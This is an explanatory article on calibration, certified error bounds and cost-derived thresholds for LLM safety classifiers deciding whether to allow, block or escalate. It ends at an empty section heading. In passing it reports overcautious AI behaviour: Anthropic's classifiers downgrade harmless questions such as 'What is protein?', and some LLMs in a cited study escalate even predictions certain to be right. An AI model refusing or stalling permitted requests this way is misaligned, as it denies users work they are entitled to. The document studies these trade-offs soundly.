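# Calibrated uncertainty and certified error bounds for LLM safety classifiers: when to allow, block or escalate

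## What a safety classifier decides, and why accuracy is not enough

A safety classifier, or guard model, labels the text going into or coming out of a large language model (LLM) as harmful or harmless under a written policy. Companies that run chatbots and AI agents add one because users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around the main model's training. Based on the classifier's output, the system allows the item, blocks it, or escalates it to a stronger model or a person. Operators usually choose a classifier by its accuracy, the share of items it labels correctly. But accuracy does not measure which kind of error the classifier makes, whether its probabilities match real frequencies, or how well its test results will carry over to live traffic.

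### Guard models, prompts and responses

Most guard models are themselves language models, only smaller. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) at Meta set the pattern with *Llama Guard*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on three quarters of about 14,000 labelled prompts and responses and kept the rest for evaluation. The model's input has four parts: a numbered list of forbidden categories, an instruction on what to classify, the conversation, and the required output format. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, for unsafe items, the categories violated. Because the policy is part of the input, an operator can change it without retraining the model. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) still calls this the prevailing design and puts current guard models at 1 to 9 billion parameters, though some fall outside that range.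 The stakes have risen since 2023 because a harmful prompt that once led only to unsafe text may now set off actions by an agent (*HaloGuard 1.0*, 2026).

Classifying prompts and classifying responses are separate tasks. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) defines prompt classification as estimating p(Y | X), where Y is the label and X is the user's prompt, and response classification as estimating p(Y | X, R), where R is the model's response. The two labels can differ within one exchange. If a user asks for bomb-making instructions and the model refuses, the prompt is harmful but the response is harmless. Inan and colleagues separated the tasks because users mostly ask for information and AI models mostly provide it. They use one model for both tasks and change only the wording of the instruction.

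OpenAI's *Moderation* guide warns developers that a refusal can still be flagged if it discusses harmful content. A response check also normally needs the whole answer, whereas a prompt check can finish before the main model writes anything. OpenAI's scores for a streamed response arrive only once the output is complete. To avoid this delay, Alibaba's Qwen Team built a streaming version of its guard model, which classifies the response token by token as the main model generates it, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025).

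### Allow, block or escalate

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) describes guard models as already deciding at scale whether to block, escalate or allow an output. More precisely, the classifier produces a label or a number, and the operator's rule turns it into an action. OpenAI tells developers to treat its moderation scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block.

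Escalation means that a stronger model or a human reviewer looks at an item before the system allows or blocks it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that when a classifier fires on a request to its Fable 5 model, the system sends the request to Opus 5, which has less biological capability. This resembles escalation but is a softened block, because the user gets a weaker answer and no stronger model or human reviewer reconsiders whether the request was harmful.

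Such rules can catch very ordinary questions. In June 2026, a writer for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and got the downgrade (*Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*). These false alarms are partly intended. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes a "safety margin" in which the company sets the classifiers to fire on some requests it knows are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones slip past. OpenAI made a similar choice. The safety documentation in its *GPT-5.6* reports that new cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than before but cause friction for harmless users.

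Qwen3Guard labels content "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". "Controversial" means that the harmfulness of the content depends on context or on whose policy applies. A model can be quite sure that an item is controversial, so the label is no substitute for a measure of uncertainty when deciding what to escalate. Operators can count controversial items as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On the Aegis benchmark of prompts, the 8-billion-parameter version has an F1 score (a summary of how many harmful items a classifier catches and how many of its flags are right) of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, it scores 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. The order reverses because the two benchmarks are labelled by different standards of what is harmful.

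### How a generative model yields a score

A language model produces text by giving every token in its vocabulary a number, called a logit, and converting the logits into probabilities for the next token. A guard model that answers "safe" or "unsafe" therefore holds more information than the word it prints. Liu and colleagues recover a probability by taking the logits of the two label tokens and renormalising over those two alone:

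$$
s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}
$$

The score $s$ is the classifier's probability that the item is harmful. Suppose the logit for "unsafe" is 3.4 and the logit for "safe" is 2.0. Then $e^{3.4}$ is about 29.96, $e^{2.0}$ is about 7.39, and the score is 29.96 / (29.96 + 7.39), or about 0.80. The score depends only on the difference between the logits, so logits of 13.4 and 12.0 would give the same result.

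The model card for *Llama Guard 3 8B* instead uses the first token's probability without renormalising. If the rest of the vocabulary held 5% of the probability in the example above, the score would be 0.76 rather than 0.80. For labels of several tokens, Lamb and colleagues multiply the token probabilities along each label and then normalise across the labels.

This arithmetic does not guarantee that 80% of the items scored 0.80 are harmful. The score measures how likely the network is to output one word rather than another, and fine-tuning trains the network to output the right word.

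Many hosted systems do not provide even that much. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested LLMs as content moderators and could read token probabilities from OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, but the interface to the newer gpt-5.4-mini, a reasoning model, hides them. The OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed* quotes an error message saying that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* shows that when a classifier blocks a request, the developer receives a refusal and a category. Sometimes the software between the model and the operator drops the score. Mozilla.ai's page on its *Llama Guard* wrapper lists the score field as empty, although the underlying open model can supply a score. An operator who receives only a verdict can ask a general-purpose model to state its confidence, as Hu did on a scale of 1 to 10, but this self-report is coarse.

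Other services return numbers that are easy to mistake for probabilities of harm. Microsoft's *Harm categories* defines severity levels from 0 to 7 for its Azure service. These rate how serious the consequences of showing the content would be, so a classifier can be certain that a remark is a mild insult and still correctly give it a low severity. OpenAI's endpoint gives a confidence between 0 and 1 for each category of harm. The highest of these scores is not the probability that the item is harmful, because the item's chance of breaking at least one rule can exceed it. Liu and colleagues left such services out of their audit because outsiders cannot simply read the scores as probabilities.

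### Three classifiers on the same traffic

Suppose three classifiers score the same 1,000 items, of which 100 are harmful. Classifier A gives every item a score of 0.1. Classifier B gives 100 items a score of 0.8, and 80 of these are harmful. It gives the other 900 a score of 0.022, and 20 of these are harmful. Classifier C sorts the items into the same two groups as B, but its scores are 0.99 and 0.001.

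Let the system flag everything that scores 0.5 or more. A flags nothing. B and C flag the same 100 items, with these results:

| B and C at a threshold of 0.5 | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Four basic quantities follow from the counts.

| Quantity | Definition | A | B and C |
|---|---|---:|---:|
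| Prevalence | Harmful items / all items | 100/1,000 = 10% | 100/1,000 = 10% |
| Miss rate | Harmful items let through / harmful items | 100/100 = 100% | 20/100 = 20% |
| False-alarm rate | Harmless items flagged / harmless items | 0/900 = 0% | 20/900 = 2.2% |
| Error rate | All wrong decisions / all items | 100/1,000 = 10% | 40/1,000 = 4% |

B and C are 96% accurate, while A is 90% accurate and catches nothing. Accuracy becomes more misleading as harmful items become rarer. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 items are harmful and B keeps the same miss rate and false-alarm rate. B then misses 2 harmful items and flags 22 harmless ones, so it is 97.6% accurate. A system that lets everything through is 99% accurate, so an operator who judged by accuracy alone would choose to have no classifier.

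Accuracy moves with prevalence because it is a weighted average of two separate error rates. With prevalence $\pi$,

$$
\text{error rate} = \pi \times \text{miss rate} + (1-\pi) \times \text{false-alarm rate}.
$$

Models with similar accuracy can make very different errors. On Hu's benchmark, where about half of the items are harmful, Google's Gemma-2-9B has 83% accuracy and OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini has 85%. But Gemma flags 27% of the harmless items and misses 7.5% of the harmful ones, while gpt-4.1-mini flags 6% of the harmless items and misses 25% of the harmful ones. If the same rates held in traffic with 10% harmful items, accuracy would be about 75% for Gemma and 92% for gpt-4.1-mini, although Gemma would still miss far fewer of the harmful items. Some models are much more lopsided. Llama-3.1-8B flags 85% of harmless items, and OLMo-2-7B misses 54% of harmful ones.

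### When the scores are wrong and the decisions are right

The miss rate and the false-alarm rate still do not separate B from C. For that one has to compare the scores with what happened. A classifier is calibrated if, among the items to which it gives a score $s$, a share $s$ is harmful:

$$
P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{score} = s) = s.
$$

| Classifier | Score | Items | Harmful items expected from the score | Harmful items found |
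|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0.8 | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 0.022 | 900 | 20 | 20 |
| C | 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 80 |
| C | 0.001 | 900 | 1 | 20 |

A and B are calibrated, while C is overconfident at both ends of its score range. As A shows, calibration alone is of little use, because a classifier can achieve it by giving every item the prevalence as its score.

B and C lead to the same decisions at a cutoff of 0.5, but to different ones when the operator acts on the probabilities. Suppose the rule is to block at 0.95 or more, allow at 0.05 or less, and escalate everything in between. With B, 100 items go to a reviewer, who can release the 20 harmless ones. With C, the system blocks all 100 without review. Now suppose the harm is grave, and the operator allows only items that score below 0.01. With B, all 1,000 items go to review. That is expensive, but the items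 in B's low group don't meet the operator's standard, because one in 45 of them is harmful. With C, the system allows all 900 items in that group, including 20 harmful ones.

C ranks items as well as B does, so an operator with enough labelled data can correct it by replacing 0.99 with 0.8 and 0.001 with 0.022. This kind of correction does not help A, because A does not distinguish between items.

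### Uncertainty about an item and uncertainty about the error rate

The 4% error rate of B is a count on 1,000 items that someone has labelled. What the operator wants to know is the risk: the expected loss on the traffic that the classifier will face. For a classifier $h$, an item $x$ with true label $z$, and a loss $\ell$ that measures how bad each answer is, the risk is

$$
R(h) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(h(x), z)\right].
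$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate on that traffic. Nobody can observe it directly, and a sample may by luck contain unusually easy items. A certificate deals with this by giving an upper bound on the risk that holds with a stated probability over the draw of the sample. Suppose the test items are independent draws from the future traffic. The exact binomial calculation then gives these 95% upper bounds:

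| Labelled items | Errors found | Observed error rate | 95% upper bound on the risk |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 4 | 4% | 8.9% |
| 1,000 | 40 | 4% | 5.2% |
| 10,000 | 400 | 4% | 4.3% |

The 95% refers to the procedure for computing the bound, not to the chance that the classifier is right about a given prompt. If many teams each drew a fresh sample and computed the bound this way, at most one in twenty would get a bound below the true risk.

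People often confuse these two uncertainties, perhaps because both are given as percentages. A score concerns one item. When B gives a prompt 0.8, there is a one-in-five chance that the prompt is harmless, and labelling another 10,000 test items will not change that. More labelled items do tighten a certificate, because it concerns an average over a fixed stream of traffic. With enough data, an operator can estimate classifier A's error rate almost exactly, at 10%, and still know nothing about any single item beyond the prevalence.

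A certified bound on the error rate also doesn't guarantee that the scores are accurate probabilities. B and C make the same decisions at a threshold of 0.5, so they get the same bounds, even though one in 45 of the items C scores at 0.001 is harmful. Lamb and colleagues therefore also bound the Brier risk, the expected squared difference between the score and the outcome.

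## Turning the costs of errors into thresholds for allowing, escalating and blocking

The cutoffs in the examples so far, such as blocking at 0.95 and allowing at 0.05, were arbitrary. An operator can derive better ones from the cost of each mistake. The method needs only a calibrated score and three costs, and it goes back to 1950s machines that read printed numerals on business documents.

### Chow's reject option

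In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked out when a character-reading machine should refuse to name a character. He assigned a loss to every combination of true character and decision, with "reject" as one of the decisions. The loss had to be higher for an error than for a rejection, and higher for a rejection than for a correct reading. The best machine computes the expected loss of each decision and chooses the decision with the lowest. Errors could have different losses, since reading a four as an asterisk may do less damage than reading it as a nine. The collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints Chow's 1957 paper and its 1970 sequel.

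The 1970 paper treats all errors as equally costly, which gives a shorter rule. The machine rejects an item when its best guess has a probability below $1-t$, where

$$
t = \frac{W_{\text{reject}} - W_{\text{correct}}}{W_{\text{error}} - W_{\text{correct}}}
$$

and each $W$ is the loss from that outcome. If an error costs 100, a rejection 2 and a correct reading nothing, then $t$ is 0.02 and the machine rejects whatever it is less than 98% sure of. Rejected items went to a rescan or a manual inspection. With two classes, the better guess is right at least half the time, so the machine never rejects when $t$ is above one half.

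### Three actions and three costs

A safety classifier's two errors, missing a harmful item and blocking a harmless one, rarely have the same cost. Let $p$ be the probability that an item is harmful, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing and that the reviewer is always right. The running example assigns a cost of 100 to a miss, 5 to a wrong block and 2 to a review.

| Action | Expected cost | In the example |
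|---|---|---:|
| Allow | $p \cdot C_{\text{miss}}$ | $100p$ |
| Block | $(1-p) \cdot C_{\text{block}}$ | $5(1-p)$ |
| Escalate | $C_{\text{review}}$ | $2$ |

Allowing has a lower expected cost than reviewing when $p$ is below $C_{\text{review}}/C_{\text{miss}}$, or 0.02. Blocking has a lower expected cost than reviewing when $p$ is above $1 - C_{\text{review}}/C_{\text{block}}$, or 0.6. The system should therefore allow below 0.02, escalate from 0.02 to 0.6 and block above 0.6. If a wrong block also cost 100, the two errors would have equal costs, as in Chow's 1970 rule, and the review band would run from 0.02 to 0.98.

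Without a reviewer, a single threshold remains, at the point where allowing and blocking cost the same:

$$
p^* = \frac{C_{\text{block}}}{C_{\text{miss}} + C_{\text{block}}} = \frac{5}{105} \approx 0.048.
$$

With these costs, the system should block even items that are 95% likely to be harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

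At $p^*$ allowing and blocking both cost 4.76, and at any other score one of them costs less. A review can therefore save money only if

$$
C_{\text{review}} < \frac{C_{\text{miss}} \cdot C_{\text{block}}}{C_{\text{miss}} + C_{\text{block}}} = \frac{500}{105} \approx 4.76.
$$

If a review costs more than that, the operator should not escalate anything.

These costs change the ranking of the three classifiers from the previous section. On the same 1,000 items, the system using B blocks the high group, which costs 100 for the 20 harmless items in it, and sends the 900 items scored 0.022 to review, which costs 1,800, for a total of 1,900. C sorts the items in the same way but scores the low group 0.001, so the system allows all 900, and the 20 harmful ones bring the total to 2,100. A scores every item 0.1, so the system sends everything to review, which costs 2,000. A does better than C, even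 though it can't tell items apart, because its scores are calibrated.

### Where the costs come from

Costs need not be monetary. Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness. He also lets the cost vary by item, as when a bank's loss depends on the size of the payment. An operator can likewise set a different $C_{\text{miss}}$ for insults than for weapons instructions.

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) set costs for a real moderation workflow that either accepts an LLM's verdict or sends it to a person for review. They priced a review as the reviewer's time multiplied by hourly pay, and an error as the revenue lost when customers leave over it. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error, so reviewing was expensive relative to the mistakes it prevented.

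Elkan's main warning is that every entry in a cost table must use the same baseline, and the formula that Bachar and colleagues print doesn't. It charges for an error when the system trusts a wrong verdict, and then credits the same amount when a reviewer catches one. With calibrated scores, that formula would escalate every verdict with less than a 68% chance of being right. Counting each error once puts the threshold at 36%. (They chose their actual threshold by trying values from 0.35 to 0.70 on held-out data, and the best ones lay near 0.5.)

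### When the reviewer makes mistakes

Suppose the reviewer misses 10% of harmful items and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones. Escalating now costs the fee plus the expected cost of the reviewer's errors:

$$
2 + 0.10 \cdot 100p + 0.05 \cdot 5(1-p) = 2.25 + 9.75p.
$$

Setting this equal to $100p$ gives a lower threshold of about 0.025, and setting it equal to $5(1-p)$ gives an upper one of about 0.19. The band was previously 0.02–0.6, so nearly all of the loss is at the top. This is because the reviewer lets through one in ten harmful items, which accounts for most of the 7.1 cost of reviewing an item with a score of 0.5. Blocking that item costs 2.5. The most that a review can be worth also falls, from 4.76 to 4.05.

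The severity of the harm matters more once the reviewer is fallible:

| Cost of a miss | No reviewer: block above | Perfect reviewer: escalate | Fallible reviewer: escalate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.2–0.6 | 0.24–0.48 |
| 100 | 0.048 | 0.02–0.6 | 0.025–0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.002–0.6 | 0.0025–0.026 |

The blocking threshold stays at 0.6 with a perfect reviewer, however grave the harm, but drops to 0.026 with the fallible reviewer when a miss costs 1,000. Under these costs, the system should block most of the gravest cases outright unless the reviewer misses far fewer than one in ten, although many operators would instinctively send them to a person.

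Review by another model can cost almost nothing. *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (2026) tested a small, fast model as a filter in front of an LLM safety reviewer that cost about $72 per million requests. The filter cut the total cost by only 4.3%, because each call to it cost a fifth as much as a review. Its lasting benefit was speed, as it released 34–41% of requests in about 0.3 seconds. When review costs this little, the escalation band depends on the reviewer's errors and the delay. Even a free reviewer with the error rates above should see only items scored between about 0.003 and 0.32.

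### What a wrong score costs

All these thresholds depend on a score of 0.01 meaning a 1% chance of harm. Suppose 5% of the items scored 0.01 are harmful. The system allows every item with that score because it is below the 0.02 threshold, and the operator expects an average cost of 1 per item. The actual average is 5, while a perfect reviewer would have cost 2 per item. Over 10,000 such items, the error in the score therefore costs the operator an extra 30,000 compared with review.

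Calibration errors add less cost at the top of the scale. If half of the items scored 0.7 are harmful, the system blocks them at an average cost of 2.5 each, when a review would have cost 2. That 20-percentage-point error wastes 0.5 per item, while a four-point error at the bottom wastes 3. An error wastes nothing unless it moves the score across a threshold. With these costs, a useful calibration test would therefore focus on scores around 0.02, where a benchmark with few harmful items among the low scores provides little evidence.

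DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove a general version for an agent that either acts on its own prediction or asks a person. If an error costs $c_w$ and human labour costs $c_\ell$, the agent should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below $1 - c_\ell/c_w$, which is Chow's rule again. If every probability is off by the same amount, the expected cost grows with that amount, whether the probabilities are too high or too low.

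They also checked whether LLMs follow such a rule by themselves. They told eight models how likely a prediction was to be correct and found the likelihood at which each model escalated half the time. This ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for two others, which means those two would escalate more than half the time even if the prediction were certain to be correct. When they told GPT-5-mini that an error cost four times as much as escalating, its share of correct choices rose from 65% to 76%, and to 87% with more reasoning. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B barely improved without extended reasoning. An operator who has a usable score is better off doing this arithmetic in ordinary code than asking the model to weigh the costs.

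Chow's 1970 paper shows how to calculate a classifier's error rate from the share of items it rejects at each threshold, without labelling any of them. The result is also unreliable if the scores are wrong. For classifier C, whose scores are 0.99 and 0.001, the calculation gives an error rate of 0.19% when nothing is rejected, but the true rate is 4%.

One remedy is to tune both thresholds on labelled data instead of treating the score as a probability. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds worked better than Chow's rule on remote-sensing images that combine data from several sensors. But the tuning needs its own data. In *Fast Models, Slow Evidence*, thresholds chosen on one half of the data led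 to at least one additional miss on the other half in 47% of the random splits.

### Correcting the score for prevalence

A common reason for wrong scores is that harmful items are much rarer in live traffic than in the data used to train or calibrate the classifier. About half of the items on Hu's benchmark are harmful, for example, while an ordinary chatbot may see 1% or less. If this is the only difference, the operator can correct each score without retraining. The correction works on odds, which are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. With an old prevalence $\pi$ and a new one $\pi'$,

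$$
\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.
$$

If a classifier is calibrated on data that are half harmful, a score of 0.9 means the odds that an item is harmful are 9 to 1. When the prevalence of harmful items falls to 1%, the prior odds fall from 1 to 1/99, so the corrected odds are 9/99 and the corrected score is about 0.083. In the running example, this moves the item from "block" to "review". The operator could instead keep the uncorrected scores and move the thresholds, allowing everything below 0.67 and blocking only above 0.993.

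*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) derives this formula from Bayes' rule, and Elkan proves an equivalent one. Both assume that harmful and harmless items each look the same as before and only their proportions have changed. This assumption is often doubtful for a safety classifier. If the calibration set contains crude requests but live attackers disguise theirs, the disguised attacks already score too low, and the correction lowers their scores further.

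The operator also has to know the new prevalence. Saerens and colleagues estimate it from unlabelled traffic. They correct all the scores using a guess at the prevalence, take the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeat until the guess stops changing. In a test on artificial data, they trained a neural network on classes of equal size and applied it to data where one class made up 10%. The method estimated 14.7% on average, and accuracy rose from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true prevalence. However, the estimate overstated the odds by about half. An error of that size can push items across a threshold as low as 0.02, so labelling a random sample of traffic is safer where the operator can afford it.

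### When reviewers are scarce

A fee of 2 per review assumes that the operator can buy as many reviews as the band requires. Most review teams have a fixed size. The operator then has to rank items by how much a review saves compared with the cheaper of allowing and blocking. Suppose 200 items arrive at each of four scores and a perfect reviewer has time for 400 of the 800:

| Score | Best action without review | Its cost | Saved by a review |
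|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 0.03 | Allow | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | Block | 4.75 | 2.75 |
| 0.30 | Block | 3.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.50 | Block | 2.50 | 0.50 |

The reviewer should take the items at 0.05 and 0.30, which saves 850. Choosing the items closest to 0.5, where the classifier is most unsure of the label, would save only 400. The operator can select the better items by calculating the review band with a higher review cost than the true one. At a review cost of 3.25, the band narrows to 0.0325–0.35 and contains exactly the 400 items at 0.05 and 0.30. As review capacity shrinks further, the band narrows toward 0.048.

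Chow solved a version of this problem in 1957 by finding the rule that makes the fewest errors at a given rejection rate. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) proves that three goals lead to the same kind of rule. The operator may assign a loss to each rejection, cap the error rate on the items the classifier decides, or fix the share of items it must decide. In each case, the best system ranks items by expected loss and rejects those above a threshold, choosing randomly among ties if needed. The goals differ only in how the operator finds the threshold.

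Real systems often use decision rules that are not jointly optimal. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026), which labels e-commerce data, first sends ambiguous or low-confidence queries to people, using thresholds tuned to a review budget. It then chooses between a cheap model and a reasoning model for the rest. The paper derives the optimal rule for the second choice but does not claim that the whole three-way policy is optimal.

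Capacity also affects how well people review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer of AI agents' actions who makes no mistakes up to a set number of cases and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further case, down to 20%. With a capacity of 25 and a test set of 125 actions, escalating everything lets 57% of the dangerous actions through, while escalating 64% lets 42% through. Turan assumed the shape of the decline and did not measure it on people, and the test set is small and full of hard cases, so the percentages mean little outside the simulation. In the running example, though, fatigue can quickly make review not worth its fee of 2. For a reviewer who wrongly blocks 5% of harmless items, this happens once the miss rate passes 53%.

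### Harms without a price

The thresholds above depend on the assumed cost of 100 for a miss. If the true cost is 1,000, the threshold for allowing an item is ten times too high, and there is no standard figure for the harm of a suicide or a leaked medical record. Turan set the cost of a missed catastrophic action at 50 times that of a false alarm, found that the lowest-cost policy was to escalate almost everything, and acknowledged that a lower ratio would have changed this result. Bachar and colleagues use a cost that can be measured, lost customers, but it covers only the platform's loss and not the harm the content did to people.

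*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) divides failures into two groups. Some have a defensible price, such as a refund paid by mistake. Others, such as a severe clinical error, can only be ranked by severity, and adding a severity score to a sum of money gives a number without a unit. For failures in the second group, the operator sets a maximum probability of occurrence per request. Only systems that stay within these limits are then compared on cost.

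Neyman–Pearson classification is a standard statistical form of this idea. *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* (2020) defines it as a method in which the operator sets a maximum miss rate and chooses the classifier with the fewest false alarms within that limit. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) gives cancer diagnosis as a typical use, because telling a sick patient they are healthy is far worse than ordering an unnecessary test.

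The cap still implies a relative cost for misses and wrong blocks. Suppose the operator of classifier B has no reviewers and wants to miss at most 10% of harmful items. Blocking the high group leaves 20 of the 100 harmful items, so the system must also block half of the low group, chosen at random. That catches 10 more harmful items and blocks 440 harmless ones. The operator is behaving as if one miss were at least as bad as 44 wrong blocks. In the running example's units, that is a cost of at least 220 per miss, compared with the 100 assumed there. An operator who finds that ratio absurd has reason to reconsider the cap.

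The two approaches also respond differently when prevalence changes. Suppose it falls from 10% to 1% and nothing else changes. The same cap keeps the miss rate fixed but now requires 484 wrong blocks for each additional catch. With fixed error costs and a perfect reviewer, the corrected score of B's low group falls from 0.022 to 0.002, so the system allows that group instead of reviewing it, and the miss rate rises from zero to 20%.

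Setting thresholds from costs assumes that the operator can justify those costs, that the scores are calibrated and that the prevalence estimate is right. A cap on the miss rate needs none of these, because it concerns only harmful items and works with any score that ranks items well. It assumes instead that someone can justify the cap chosen, and that the labelled harmful items resemble the ones that will arrive. It also doesn't limit the number of harmful items that get through. If a million items arrive each day, a 10% miss rate lets through 1,000 harmful items a day when 1% are harmful, and 10,000 when 10% are. The limit per request that Abbas and colleagues propose does control this number, but it again requires knowing the prevalence. For grave harms, a cap is more honest, because any cost would be invented to produce the threshold the operator already wanted. The operator can then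 use costs to decide how to divide the remaining traffic between blocking and review.

A cap on the error rate also has to hold on future traffic, which passing a test does not ensure. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) notes that a classifier tuned to meet the limit exactly on a sample has a substantial chance of exceeding it in the population. If the threshold is set to miss exactly 10% of the harmful test items, the true miss rate will be above 10% about half the time. The operator therefore needs a safety margin, and its size depends on how many harmful examples the sample contains.

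## Measuring the quality of the probabilities

Thresholds derived from costs need calibrated scores. To check calibration, an operator has to compare many scores with their outcomes, because a single outcome shows only whether the item was harmful, not how probable that was. The common ways of making this comparison give different rankings of classifiers A, B and C from the running example, and some rank the wrong one first.

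### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

Let $z$ be 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a harmless one, and let $s$ be the classifier's score. The two standard penalties are

$$
\text{Brier: } (s-z)^2, \qquad \text{logarithmic: } -\ln s \text{ if } z=1, \quad -\ln(1-s) \text{ if } z=0.
$$

The operator averages either penalty over a labelled sample, and lower is better. Some papers add up the squared errors for both labels, which doubles every Brier score. The two penalties differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. A harmful item with a score of 0.001 has a Brier penalty of 0.998 and a logarithmic penalty of 6.9. If the score falls to 0.00001, the Brier penalty hardly changes, while the logarithmic penalty rises to 11.5. At a score of exactly zero the logarithmic penalty is infinite, so a single harmful item whose score is rounded to zero makes the whole average infinite. The Brier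 penalty never exceeds 1, which is one reason Lamb and colleagues can certify an upper bound on it.

Both penalties are proper scoring rules, which means a classifier minimizes its expected penalty by reporting the true probability. A rule is strictly proper if no other probability does equally well. *Strictly proper scoring rules, prediction, and estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2007), first issued as a technical report in 2005, is the standard account of the theory.

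The proofs are short. Suppose a share $q$ of some group of items is harmful and the classifier gives all of them the score $s$. The expected Brier penalty is

$$
q(1-s)^2 + (1-q)s^2 = (s-q)^2 + q(1-q).
$$

The last term doesn't depend on $s$, and the squared term is zero only at $s=q$. The expected logarithmic penalty is $-q\ln s-(1-q)\ln(1-s)$, and its derivative with respect to $s$ is

$$
\frac{s-q}{s(1-s)}.
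$$

This is negative below $q$ and positive above it, so the minimum is again at $s=q$ and nowhere else.

Accuracy is also proper, but not strictly proper. If 80% of a group is harmful, any score above 0.5 leads to the same label and the same accuracy, so accuracy cannot separate B from C.

### A penalty that rewards exaggeration

The plain distance $|s-z|$ looks just as reasonable as its square. Its expected value is

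$$
q(1-s)+(1-q)s = q+(1-2q)s,
$$

which is a straight line in $s$, so the minimum always lies at one end. When 80% of the items are harmful, an honest score of 0.8 has an expected penalty of 0.32, and a score of 1 has a penalty of only 0.20. Gneiting and Raftery discuss the same rule in the form of a reward, the linear score, and show that it is improper despite its intuitive appeal.

On the 1,000 items of the running example, the average distance is 0.071 for B and 0.041 for C. An operator who chose the classifier with the lower average would pick C, which is overconfident. Tuning a classifier to minimize this average would push every score towards 0 or 1 and leave nothing in the review band.

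### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

A single average doesn't show whether a classifier has bad probabilities or simply cannot tell items apart. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy separated the two. Suppose the classifier uses $K$ distinct scores. It gives the score $s_k$ to $n_k$ of the $N$ items, a share $o_k$ of those is harmful, and the prevalence in the whole sample is $\pi$. Then

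$$
\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{N}(s_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{N}(o_k-\pi)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\pi(1-\pi)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.
$$

The calibration term, which meteorologists call reliability, is the squared gap between scores and frequencies, so zero is best. Resolution measures how far the classifier separates groups with more harm from groups with less, and higher is better. The uncertainty term depends only on the data.

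| | A | B | C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Calibration | 0 | 0 | 0.0040 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.0544 | 0.0544 |
| Uncertainty | 0.0900 | 0.0900 | 0.0900 |
| Brier score | 0.0900 | 0.0356 | 0.0396 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.325 | 0.146 | 0.232 |

A gives every item the prevalence as its score, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score only equals the uncertainty term. This constant forecast is the baseline a classifier has to beat. Overconfidence makes C's Brier score 0.0040, or about 11%, worse than B's. C's logarithmic score is 59% worse than B's because of the 20 harmful items it scores at 0.001. Zhu and Ebert point out that a statistical correction can always repair calibration but cannot improve resolution.

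Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives an easier way to compute the terms. The calibration term is the improvement in the Brier score when every score is replaced by the observed frequency for that score. The resolution is the difference between this improved Brier score and that of the constant forecast. Recalibrating C gives B, so the calibration term for C is 0.0396 − 0.0356 = 0.0040. The same subtraction works for the logarithmic score, and Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extends the decomposition to forecasts with more than two outcomes.

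Real guard models give almost every item a different score, so the analyst has to group scores into bins, and then Murphy's three terms no longer add up exactly. Siegert's subtraction avoids that mismatch, but frequencies computed from a sample still fit that sample too well. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that sample estimates overstate what recalibration could achieve. An operator can guard against this by fitting the recalibration on one half of the data and scoring it on the other.

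### The Brier score as an average over thresholds

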